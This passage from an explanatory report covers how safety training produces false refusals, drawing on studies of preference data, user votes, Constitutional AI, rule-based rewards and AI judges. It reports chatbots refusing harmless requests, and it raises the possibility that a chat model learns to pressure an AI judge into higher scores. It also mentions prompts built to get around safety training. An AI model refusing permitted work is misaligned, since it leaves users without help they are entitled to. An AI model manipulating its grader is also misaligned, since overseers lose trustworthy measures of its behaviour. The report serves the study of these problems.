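The filtered data give weaker evidence about words for groups. Filtering reduced false refusals in two of the three models, but all three also refused fewer harmful prompts. Some of the improvement may have come from training on fewer safety examples. The researchers could have tested this by removing the same number of examples at random, but they didn't do so in any of their three versions.

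In a second test, the researchers compared groups by inserting each of the 50 words into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the harmless prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those containing "young" and 20% of those containing "older". Training on the filtered data lowered the rate for almost every group. This supports the researchers' explanation, although the drop could again be due to the smaller amount of safety data.

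Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they probably included some of the confused apologies. Users get no answer either way, but confused apologies and refusals have different causes. A developer could fix confused apologies by giving annotators better answers to choose from, while fixing refusals triggered by the word "Hispanic" would require more harmless prompts containing that word.

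The audit shows that the contents of a preference dataset can cause false refusals, but it does not separate the effect of annotators' choices from that of the prompts, because filtering removed whole comparisons. To isolate the choices, researchers would have to keep the same prompts and answers and change only which answer the annotator preferred. OpenAI's repair of its refuse-everything model does not isolate them either, because it also changed the answers by adding refusals that annotators had rarely seen.

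The link between Llama 2's behaviour and the labels is only inferred. The behaviour fits the pattern in Anthropic's data, but Anthropic's comparisons were a small part of what Meta used, and Meta has not published the rest.

### What users think of refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand, then trained a classifier on them to find refusals in the rest. The table shows how each kind of answer did.

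| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal because the chatbot can't help | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Users didn't seem to mind warnings if the chatbot still helped, since answers with an ethical warning did about as well as ordinary ones. They judged refusals less harshly when the refusal was longer and related to their request, or when the prompt was clearly sensitive.

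The classifier labelled about 88% of test answers correctly, and its errors may make users' dislike of refusals look weaker than it is. It labelled only 2,655 of nearly 100,000 answers as ethical refusals. If it had mistaken 1% of the ordinary answers for ethical refusals, about a third of those 2,655 would have been ordinary answers, which win users' votes much more often. These votes also include refusals of harmful requests, so they don't measure how users feel about false refusals alone.

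Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested different ways of refusing in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Participants imagined having either a harmless or a malicious reason for each request. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Over eight requests, each participant saw five kinds of reply:

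- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- an offer of help with something related
- partial help, with general information but no details that the user could act on
- a full answer

Participants gave 3,840 sets of ratings, scoring the replies on qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. They liked full answers best, whatever motive they imagined. Partial help came next, lowering positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, relative to a full answer. The imagined motive made little difference overall, although people playing malicious users disliked being correctly refused even more than those playing innocent users disliked being wrongly refused.

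Partial help may have scored well because participants didn't notice that it was a refusal. Zheng and colleagues defined it as deliberately vague, without phrases such as "I can't". A vague answer might work well for jokes, but someone asking about drug interactions could mistake it for a complete answer. In that case, an answer that clearly marked what was left out would be more useful, even if users rated it lower.

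The researchers also found that nine chatbots rarely gave partial help and that reward models often ranked it last. Several reward models ranked a flat refusal first when the prompt included a malicious motive. Training a chatbot on those scores would do little to teach it the kind of refusal that participants preferred.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with answers the chatbot had made up than with honest refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which supports Anthropic's preference for refusals that give reasons.

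Kireyev measured what people did after a refusal, using chat logs from two research projects. Chatbots' wording is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Kireyev could therefore compare near-identical prompts to estimate how much the refusal itself affected whether the user sent another message.

In 7 of the 13 cases where the estimate was precise enough, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, compared with 9.8 points for a version from January 2024.

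Simply comparing users whose requests were refused with users whose requests were answered would have greatly exaggerated some of these effects. For the model Koala-13B, the difference shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment, because people who send risky prompts are more likely to leave anyway.

Users who stay in the chat after a refusal may still be unhappy. Among heavy users of GPT-3.5, 78% of the messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Many people in these logs were enthusiasts testing the models, so ordinary customers may react differently.

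### Why users and safety annotators disagree

A Chatbot Arena user who wants a phishing email has no reason to vote for a refusal, and the people who would receive the email don't get a vote. Safety annotators work from a policy under which they also consider those recipients.

These two kinds of judgement would train a reward model in opposite directions. Excluding ties, ethical refusals in the Arena lost 51 contests for every 8 they won. A reward model trained only on these results would score a refusal about 1.9 points (log(51/8)) below the other answer. If 95% of safety annotators preferred a refusal to a phishing email, a model trained on their choices would score the refusal about 2.9 points above the email.

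On harmless requests, the user's vote is often better evidence than an annotator's rating, because the user knows what they meant. A developer could therefore give users' votes more weight on harmless prompts and annotators' ratings more weight on dangerous ones, but it would first have to sort the prompts correctly.

Language models used as judges fall between the two groups. In Pasch (2025), *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same Arena answers. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among users. The models declared fewer ties than users, which raised the win rates of ordinary answers too. With ties excluded, ethical refusals still won about 38% of GPT-4o's decisions and 32% of Llama's, compared with 14% of users' votes.

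### Training on users' reactions

A developer could save money on annotators by learning from how users reply to a chatbot's answers. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *WildReward*, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort users' reactions by how satisfied the users seemed. They also counted some neutral messages as positive when the user had praised a nearby answer on the same subject. This gave them about 186,000 examples for training a reward model to predict whether an answer would satisfy the user.

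However, users also complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find complaints about justified refusals and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total. They then trained the smaller of their two reward models with and without these corrections and tested which answers each version scored higher.

| Training data | Preferred a refusal to a sensitive request | Preferred a helpful answer to a normal request |
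|---|---|---|
| With the 572 corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the 572 corrections, the reward model scored helpful answers higher almost everywhere, in line with users' preferences. With them, it usually scored refusals higher for sensitive requests, but it also ranked the wrong answer higher for 28% of normal ones. Keeping the corrections but leaving out the extra positive examples reduced the share of sensitive requests where refusals scored higher to 68.3%, so the balance also depended on those examples.

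These figures describe a reward model rather than a chatbot. Peng and colleagues also used their reward models to train a chat model, which improved at mathematics, following instructions and creative writing, but those gains don't show what it would refuse. A chatbot trained on the uncorrected reactions would probably make fewer false refusals and give more unsafe answers. Preventing those unsafe answers still required choosing which complaints to ignore, and the experiment used gpt-oss-120b to do this.

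## Replacing human safety labels with written rules and AI judges

When a developer changes its policy on refusals, annotators may have to redo thousands of ratings. If a language model does the judging, which researchers call AI feedback, the developer can edit the written rules and have the model judge every answer again. AI feedback is also much cheaper than human labelling, but people still have to write the rules and check whether the model applies them correctly.

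### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all human comparisons about harm with a model's choices, but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

The first stage of training produces example answers for supervised fine-tuning. It starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which will comply with many harmful requests:

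1. The model answers an adversarial prompt. For example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. The researchers tell the model to identify anything harmful in its answer. It writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
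4. The model repeats the critique and the rewrite with another randomly chosen principle, for a total of four revisions.

Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content.

The second stage produces comparisons. The newly trained model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a separate "feedback model" receives the conversation, both answers and one of the principles. Under one principle, it picks the answer that is less harmful and more like what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.

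Anthropic recorded the probability the feedback model assigned to each answer, not just which one it rated higher. If one answer gets 80%, the comparison has the same effect on the reward model as four out of five annotators preferring that answer.

The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose between two answers. It then gave almost every choice a probability near 0% or 100%, and chat models trained on those choices gave more extreme answers. Anthropic therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so even the clearest choice counted no more than a three-to-two split among annotators.

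The final reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then worked as usual.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting chat model significantly more harmless than one trained on human harm labels. It almost always explained its objections instead of evading. However, the annotators who produced those labels had rewarded evasive answers, and Anthropic told the crowdworkers comparing the models to mark such answers down. The result shows that written principles can replace a flawed set of human labels, but not that a model judges harm better than well-instructed people.

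With too much of this training, some chat models became overly harsh or added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers to adversarial prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and the answers seemed to improve. With human labels, the same fix would have required new instructions and new comparisons.

### Labelling the same comparisons with people and a model

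Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Using Anthropic's published harmlessness comparisons, they trained one reward model on the human annotators' choices and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2 language model. They then used each reward model to train a chat model.

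The researchers gave PaLM 2 each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because an answer's position can affect a language model's choice. They then averaged the two results.

Human raters then judged 88% of answers harmless from the chat model trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the model before either kind of training. Yet PaLM 2's labels had matched the annotators' on only about 70% of the comparisons. Departing from the human labels may have helped, since Anthropic's own researchers had also often disagreed with its crowdworkers.

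This test didn't count false refusals, so the 88% doesn't show whether AI labels cause fewer of them. Lee and colleagues tested helpfulness on separately trained models, where human and AI labels did about equally well. The human labels came from the dataset in which Chehbouni and colleagues later found many confused, unhelpful answers marked as the less harmful choice, so AI labels might have had less of an advantage over better human labels.

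Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling. They also found that combining the two kinds of labels did no better than using human labels alone.

AI feedback has done worse elsewhere. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that basic AI feedback made a chat model win more head-to-head comparisons but lowered people's satisfaction rate by 4.58%. The labelling model was less accurate on some tasks, so the reward model learned little about whether answers were correct. A revised method that made the AI labels more reliable on those tasks raised satisfaction by 2.08%. These results concern the quality of answers more than refusals, but an AI judge that can't reliably identify correct chemistry answers may also fail to identify dangerous ones.

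### How rule-based rewards work

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted more control over which requests their chat model refused and how. They had noticed that language models were more accurate when answering one narrow question than when applying a whole policy, so they broke their policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "contains forbidden content".

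A language model called the grader reads the prompt and the answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. Written rules combine the statements into five classes, ranging from an ideal answer to one with forbidden content. During reinforcement learning, the chat model's reward is:

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here r is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each φ is the grader's probability for a statement or a class, and each w is its weight. For prompts that call for a hard refusal, OpenAI used 20 of these probabilities.

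Suppose a user asks for malicious code disguised as a website. To keep the sum short, this example uses only four classes, with weights that OpenAI set by hand for one of its tests:

- ideal refusal: 1
- acceptable refusal with flaws in its style: 1/3
- unacceptable answer without forbidden content: −1/3
- answer with forbidden content: −1

If the grader gives a short apology a 90% chance of being ideal and a 10% chance of being merely acceptable, the rules add 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93. The table shows the totals for three answers, using made-up helpfulness scores and grader probabilities.

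| Answer | Helpfulness score | Added by the rules | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, but I can't help you with that." | 0.4 | 0.93 | 1.33 |
| A refusal that calls the request reprehensible | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| The malicious code | 2.0 | −0.97 | 1.03 |

The rules give the short apology the highest reward, which the code would otherwise have by a wide margin. But the code still scores above the judgemental refusal. Under OpenAI's policy it should score below it, so these weights are too small for this example.

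OpenAI normally had a program find the weights. For each harmful prompt, a model generated one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one unsafe answer. The program then adjusted the weights to reduce this loss for each pair of answers:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

R_worse and R_better are the total rewards of the worse and better answers. The loss is zero only if the better answer leads by at least one point. The apology leads the code by 0.30 points, so that pair has a loss of 0.70. The judgemental refusal trails the code by 0.73, giving a loss of 1.73. Multiplying all four weights by about 3.3 would reduce both losses to zero. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

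The researchers also labelled 518 answers by hand, marking whether each statement was true. On these answers, the largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. The 93.6% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers had used some of the same answers to improve the grader's instructions.

The rules score every answer the chat model writes during training, so a false refusal loses reward immediately. This avoids the problem that spoiled OpenAI's first human-labelled dataset, which had too few badly rated refusals.

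### Rules compared with human labels

OpenAI trained three versions of a chat model about the size of GPT-4. One had no safety training, one learned from human safety labels, and one learned from the rules. Researchers on the team then judged the answers:

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
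| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

With rules instead of human labels, false refusals fell from 15.3% to 3.0%, but unsafe answers rose from zero to 2.7%. An automatic test on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat showed a similar difference in safety, with 0.2% of answers marked unsafe after training on human labels, 4.0% after training with rules, and 30.7% with no safety training. The rules probably make a better general-purpose chatbot, unless the extra unsafe answers include something like instructions for a weapon.

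Mu and colleagues summarised the results with an F1 score, which weights the two percentages equally. The model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the one trained on human labels scored 91.7. But the model with no safety training scored 95.8, so by this measure training on OpenAI's human labels was worse than no safety training at all. Few developers would agree, so it is better to look at the two error rates separately.

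The evaluators were OpenAI researchers who knew the policy extremely well. They saw the answers in random order, without knowing which model had written each one. They were good judges of whether an answer followed OpenAI's policy, but not of whether the public would find it acceptable. They used only 353 prompts, so the 2.7% represents about ten unsafe answers at most.

The human annotators followed one set of instructions, and the team had already added stock refusals to fill a gap in the resulting data. Annotators with better instructions might have produced a model that refused fewer harmless prompts. The experiment also changed both who judged the answers and which answers they judged. In the human version, people judged a fixed set of answers and a reward model learned from their judgments. In the other version, a grader judged new answers throughout training. Some of the improvement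 may have come from judging new answers rather than from replacing the human judges.

OpenAI's tests on a smaller model show how much the results depend on the strength of the rules. The table again corrects columns that appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix.

| Safety reward | Unsafe answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.7% | 24.7% |
| Human labels and rules | 3.8% | 8.3% |
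| Rules with fitted weights | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Rules with hand-set weights | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| Rules with hand-set weights multiplied by 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |

With the strongest weights, the model was nearly as safe as the one trained on human labels and made half as many false refusals. A developer can therefore choose a different balance without collecting more labels. These figures may overstate how well the rules work, though, because the automatic test used the same kinds of statements that the rules had rewarded in training.

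### Newer methods, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company had used such rules since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to continue doing so. It suggests combining them with human feedback for qualities that are hard to reduce to rules, such as whether an essay is coherent.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI trains the model on the text of its safety policies and teaches it to work out which parts apply to a request. This could help when a user disguises a harmful request in code, because the model can decode it and check the policy before answering. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that a judge model then scores the answers against the policy, in place of the human labels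 used in RLHF.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that a complete policy is long, so training the model to remember it is more practical than including it in every prompt. In the paper's experiments, stronger reasoning models ("teachers") produced training examples for weaker ones. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, so the quality of this training depends partly on which model writes the examples.

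According to the original paper, *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), OpenAI needed no human-written reasoning or answers for this training. The method made models harder to trick and reduced false refusals. People still wrote the policies and may have compared answers in other parts of training.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, an approach that focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the model should refuse the request. The aim is to give as much help as the policy allows. For example, if someone asks about a poisonous gas, the chatbot might explain the symptoms of exposure and how to ventilate a room, but not how to make the gas. Lyu and Rahmani (2026) note in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* that safe-completions, deliberative alignment and rule-based rewards all still rely on a language model to decide whether an answer follows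 the rules.

NVIDIA, the chip company, has published more detail than most developers about its safety comparisons. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it generated them automatically:

| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe answer | An unsafe answer |
| Harmless | A safe, ordinary answer | A false refusal |

NVIDIA got false refusals by giving models harmless prompts along with instructions to refuse. It got unsafe answers by using prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, or by collecting harmful answers that a safety classifier had caught. Five different models wrote answers to each prompt, and NVIDIA picked one suitable pair at random.

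Every harmless prompt comes with a false refusal for the reward model to score lower, which was not the case in OpenAI's first human dataset. However, refusals written on instruction may be easier to recognise than those a chat model produces on its own, such as a vague answer without an explicit refusal.

NVIDIA also trained its reward model on human preferences, using annotators' comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset and votes by Chatbot Arena users. The Chatbot Arena users strongly disliked refusals, so the synthetic safety pairs may have been needed to stop the reward model from learning to favour complying with every request.

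Anthropic and OpenAI have also changed the written rules. In January 2026, Anthropic announced *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in training. It replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need judgement for situations the instructions don't cover.

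A chatbot trained on broad values may handle unexpected requests better than one trained on a list of rules, but its answers are harder to grade. It is much easier to check whether an answer contains an apology than whether it respects human agency. Outsiders can read a public constitution or Model Spec to learn how a company wants its chatbot to behave, but they can't work out from the rules alone how much of the labelling people still do.

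### What people still do

None of these methods removes people entirely. The table shows how the work is divided in four of them.

| Method | Work done by models | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Comparing answers for harm, and writing 140,335 adversarial prompts | Writing the 16 principles and 42,496 adversarial prompts, comparing answers for helpfulness, and testing the result |
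| Rule-based rewards | Grading answers during training, and writing examples | Writing the policies and rules, labelling 518 answers, comparing answers for helpfulness, and testing the result |
| Deliberative alignment | Writing the reasoning and answers, and judging them | Writing the safety policies |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Writing safe answers, unsafe answers and false refusals | Making general comparisons between answers |

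People produce fewer labels, but each one matters more. A careless annotator might spoil a few hundred comparisons out of many thousands. But if one of OpenAI's researchers misunderstood a statement while labelling the 518 answers, the team might have adjusted the grader to repeat that mistake on every answer in training.

The people who write the rules also make decisions that annotators used to make case by case. Anthropic's researchers chose their original 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and said that a wider group should develop future ones. OpenAI's researchers began their experiment with finished policies and assumed that the people affected had already discussed them. A grader can apply those policies consistently even if they are the wrong ones.

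### Mistakes and biases in AI labels

Lee and colleagues warn that a model used for labelling may pass its biases on to the chat model, and that training may amplify them. For fields such as medicine and law, they recommend treating labels from trained human experts as the standard.

Human annotators are biased too, but a developer usually has many of them, so some of their individual mistakes cancel out. A single AI judge is more likely to make the same mistake on every similar prompt, and the reward model will learn that mistake as if it were part of the policy. Collecting more labels from the same judge won't correct the mistake. One possible example is that language models tend to rate ethical refusals much more favourably than Chatbot Arena users do.

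To look for mistakes, Lyu and Rahmani had an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, fill in a form for each prompt and answer, recording details such as the topic, whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight fixed rules then determined which answer was better. For example, refusing is justified if the topic is sensitive and the user wants a method or instructions. Anyone who disagrees with a label can see which entry or rule produced it.

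The researchers compared the model's entries for 200 prompts with those of six people. The model filled in the form properly for 192 prompts. For the other eight, it refused the task or offered emotional support, as if it were talking to the person who had written the prompt. All eight were among the 22 prompts about self-harm that the researchers had marked as harmful. A developer who saw only the overall success rate of 96% could miss that labelling had failed on more than a third of these 22 prompts.

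The model also overcounted requests for step-by-step instructions. It agreed with the human majority on this question 76.4% of the time, and in all 43 disagreements it said the user wanted such instructions when most of the people said otherwise. Under the eight rules, this kind of mistake can cause a false refusal to be labelled "justified". The study didn't measure how often that happened, but the errors wouldn't cancel out because they were all in the same direction.

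An earlier version of the labelling system read the prompt again alongside each answer, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently depending on which answer came with it. The researchers fixed this by having the model read each prompt once and use that description for both answers.

They then trained Gemma 4 12B, a chat model from Google, on 443 pairs labelled in two ways. One set of labels came from the form and rules, and the other from asking Llama directly for a verdict on each answer. The two sets differed on 93 pairs.

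| Training labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Form and rules | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Direct verdicts | 45.58% | 84.76% |

The rules reduced false refusals by about 5 percentage points compared with direct verdicts, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. This supports OpenAI's view that models judge better when the task is broken into narrow questions. But Lyu and Rahmani selected the pairs using their own method, which may have biased the comparison in its favour, and they counted refusals by searching for fixed word patterns. The model still refused two-fifths of a difficult set of harmless prompts.

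The choice of judge also matters. When the researchers had two other language models describe the prompts, about 9% and 10% of the 465 labels they had originally kept were reversed.

### Judges that change their minds

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested whether AI judges give consistent verdicts. The researchers gave nine leading models borderline items to judge, such as whether an answer was safe or a text was toxic. They then asked again with trivial changes to the prompt or with the arguments in a different order. On average, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

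The researchers then challenged the judges, sometimes by expressing mild doubt and sometimes by falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed. The judges changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts over ten turns of scripted challenges, and between 62% and 91% when another language model argued with them and adapted to their replies.

On the tasks with known answers, 56% to 63% of the changes made under scripted pressure moved the verdict away from the correct label, as did 70% of those caused by the persuasive model. A judge that gives the same verdict when asked again may still be easy to persuade. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent when the researchers repeated a question, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

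For safety training, the 2% to 9% figure is usually more relevant, because a judge normally gives one verdict that nobody challenges. That is a modest amount of noise compared with the disagreement among human annotators, although Meta didn't test people on the same items and deliberately chose difficult ones. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, judges changed their verdicts less often under scripted pressure, but just as often in response to arguments from the other model.

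Pressure on the judge could still matter during reinforcement learning, because the judge reads whatever the chat model writes. If the judge gives higher scores to answers with insistent claims of safety, the chat model will learn to write more of them. Meta's experiment didn't test this, but its results give developers a reason to check for it.

The form of the judgement can also affect which mistakes a judge makes. When judges with only two options changed their verdicts, they tended to move to the stricter one, such as "unsafe". On a five-point scale, they tended to move towards the more permissive end. A developer using yes-or-no verdicts might therefore get more false refusals than one using a scale, at least if something in the answers puts pressure on the judge.

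### Keeping people involved

OpenAI acknowledges that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight. Bai and colleagues were similarly concerned that, with Constitutional AI, developers who no longer need people to provoke and judge a chatbot may release one that few people have examined.

They also made a good argument on the other side, that anybody can read 16 principles but tens of thousands of human comparisons are too many to read and understand together. Automated labelling can also spare people the unpleasant work of reading harmful answers all day. But the principles alone don't show how a model will apply them, as the false requests for instructions in Lyu and Rahmani's study demonstrate, so people also need to check the labels and the finished chatbot.

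Meta's results suggest one way to decide which labels to check. Initial disagreement among the nine models about an item was the best predictor of whether a judge would change its verdict. A developer could have several models judge each answer and send the disputed ones to human annotators. It would also need people to check a random sample of the labels on which the models agreed, since the models may all have made the same mistake.
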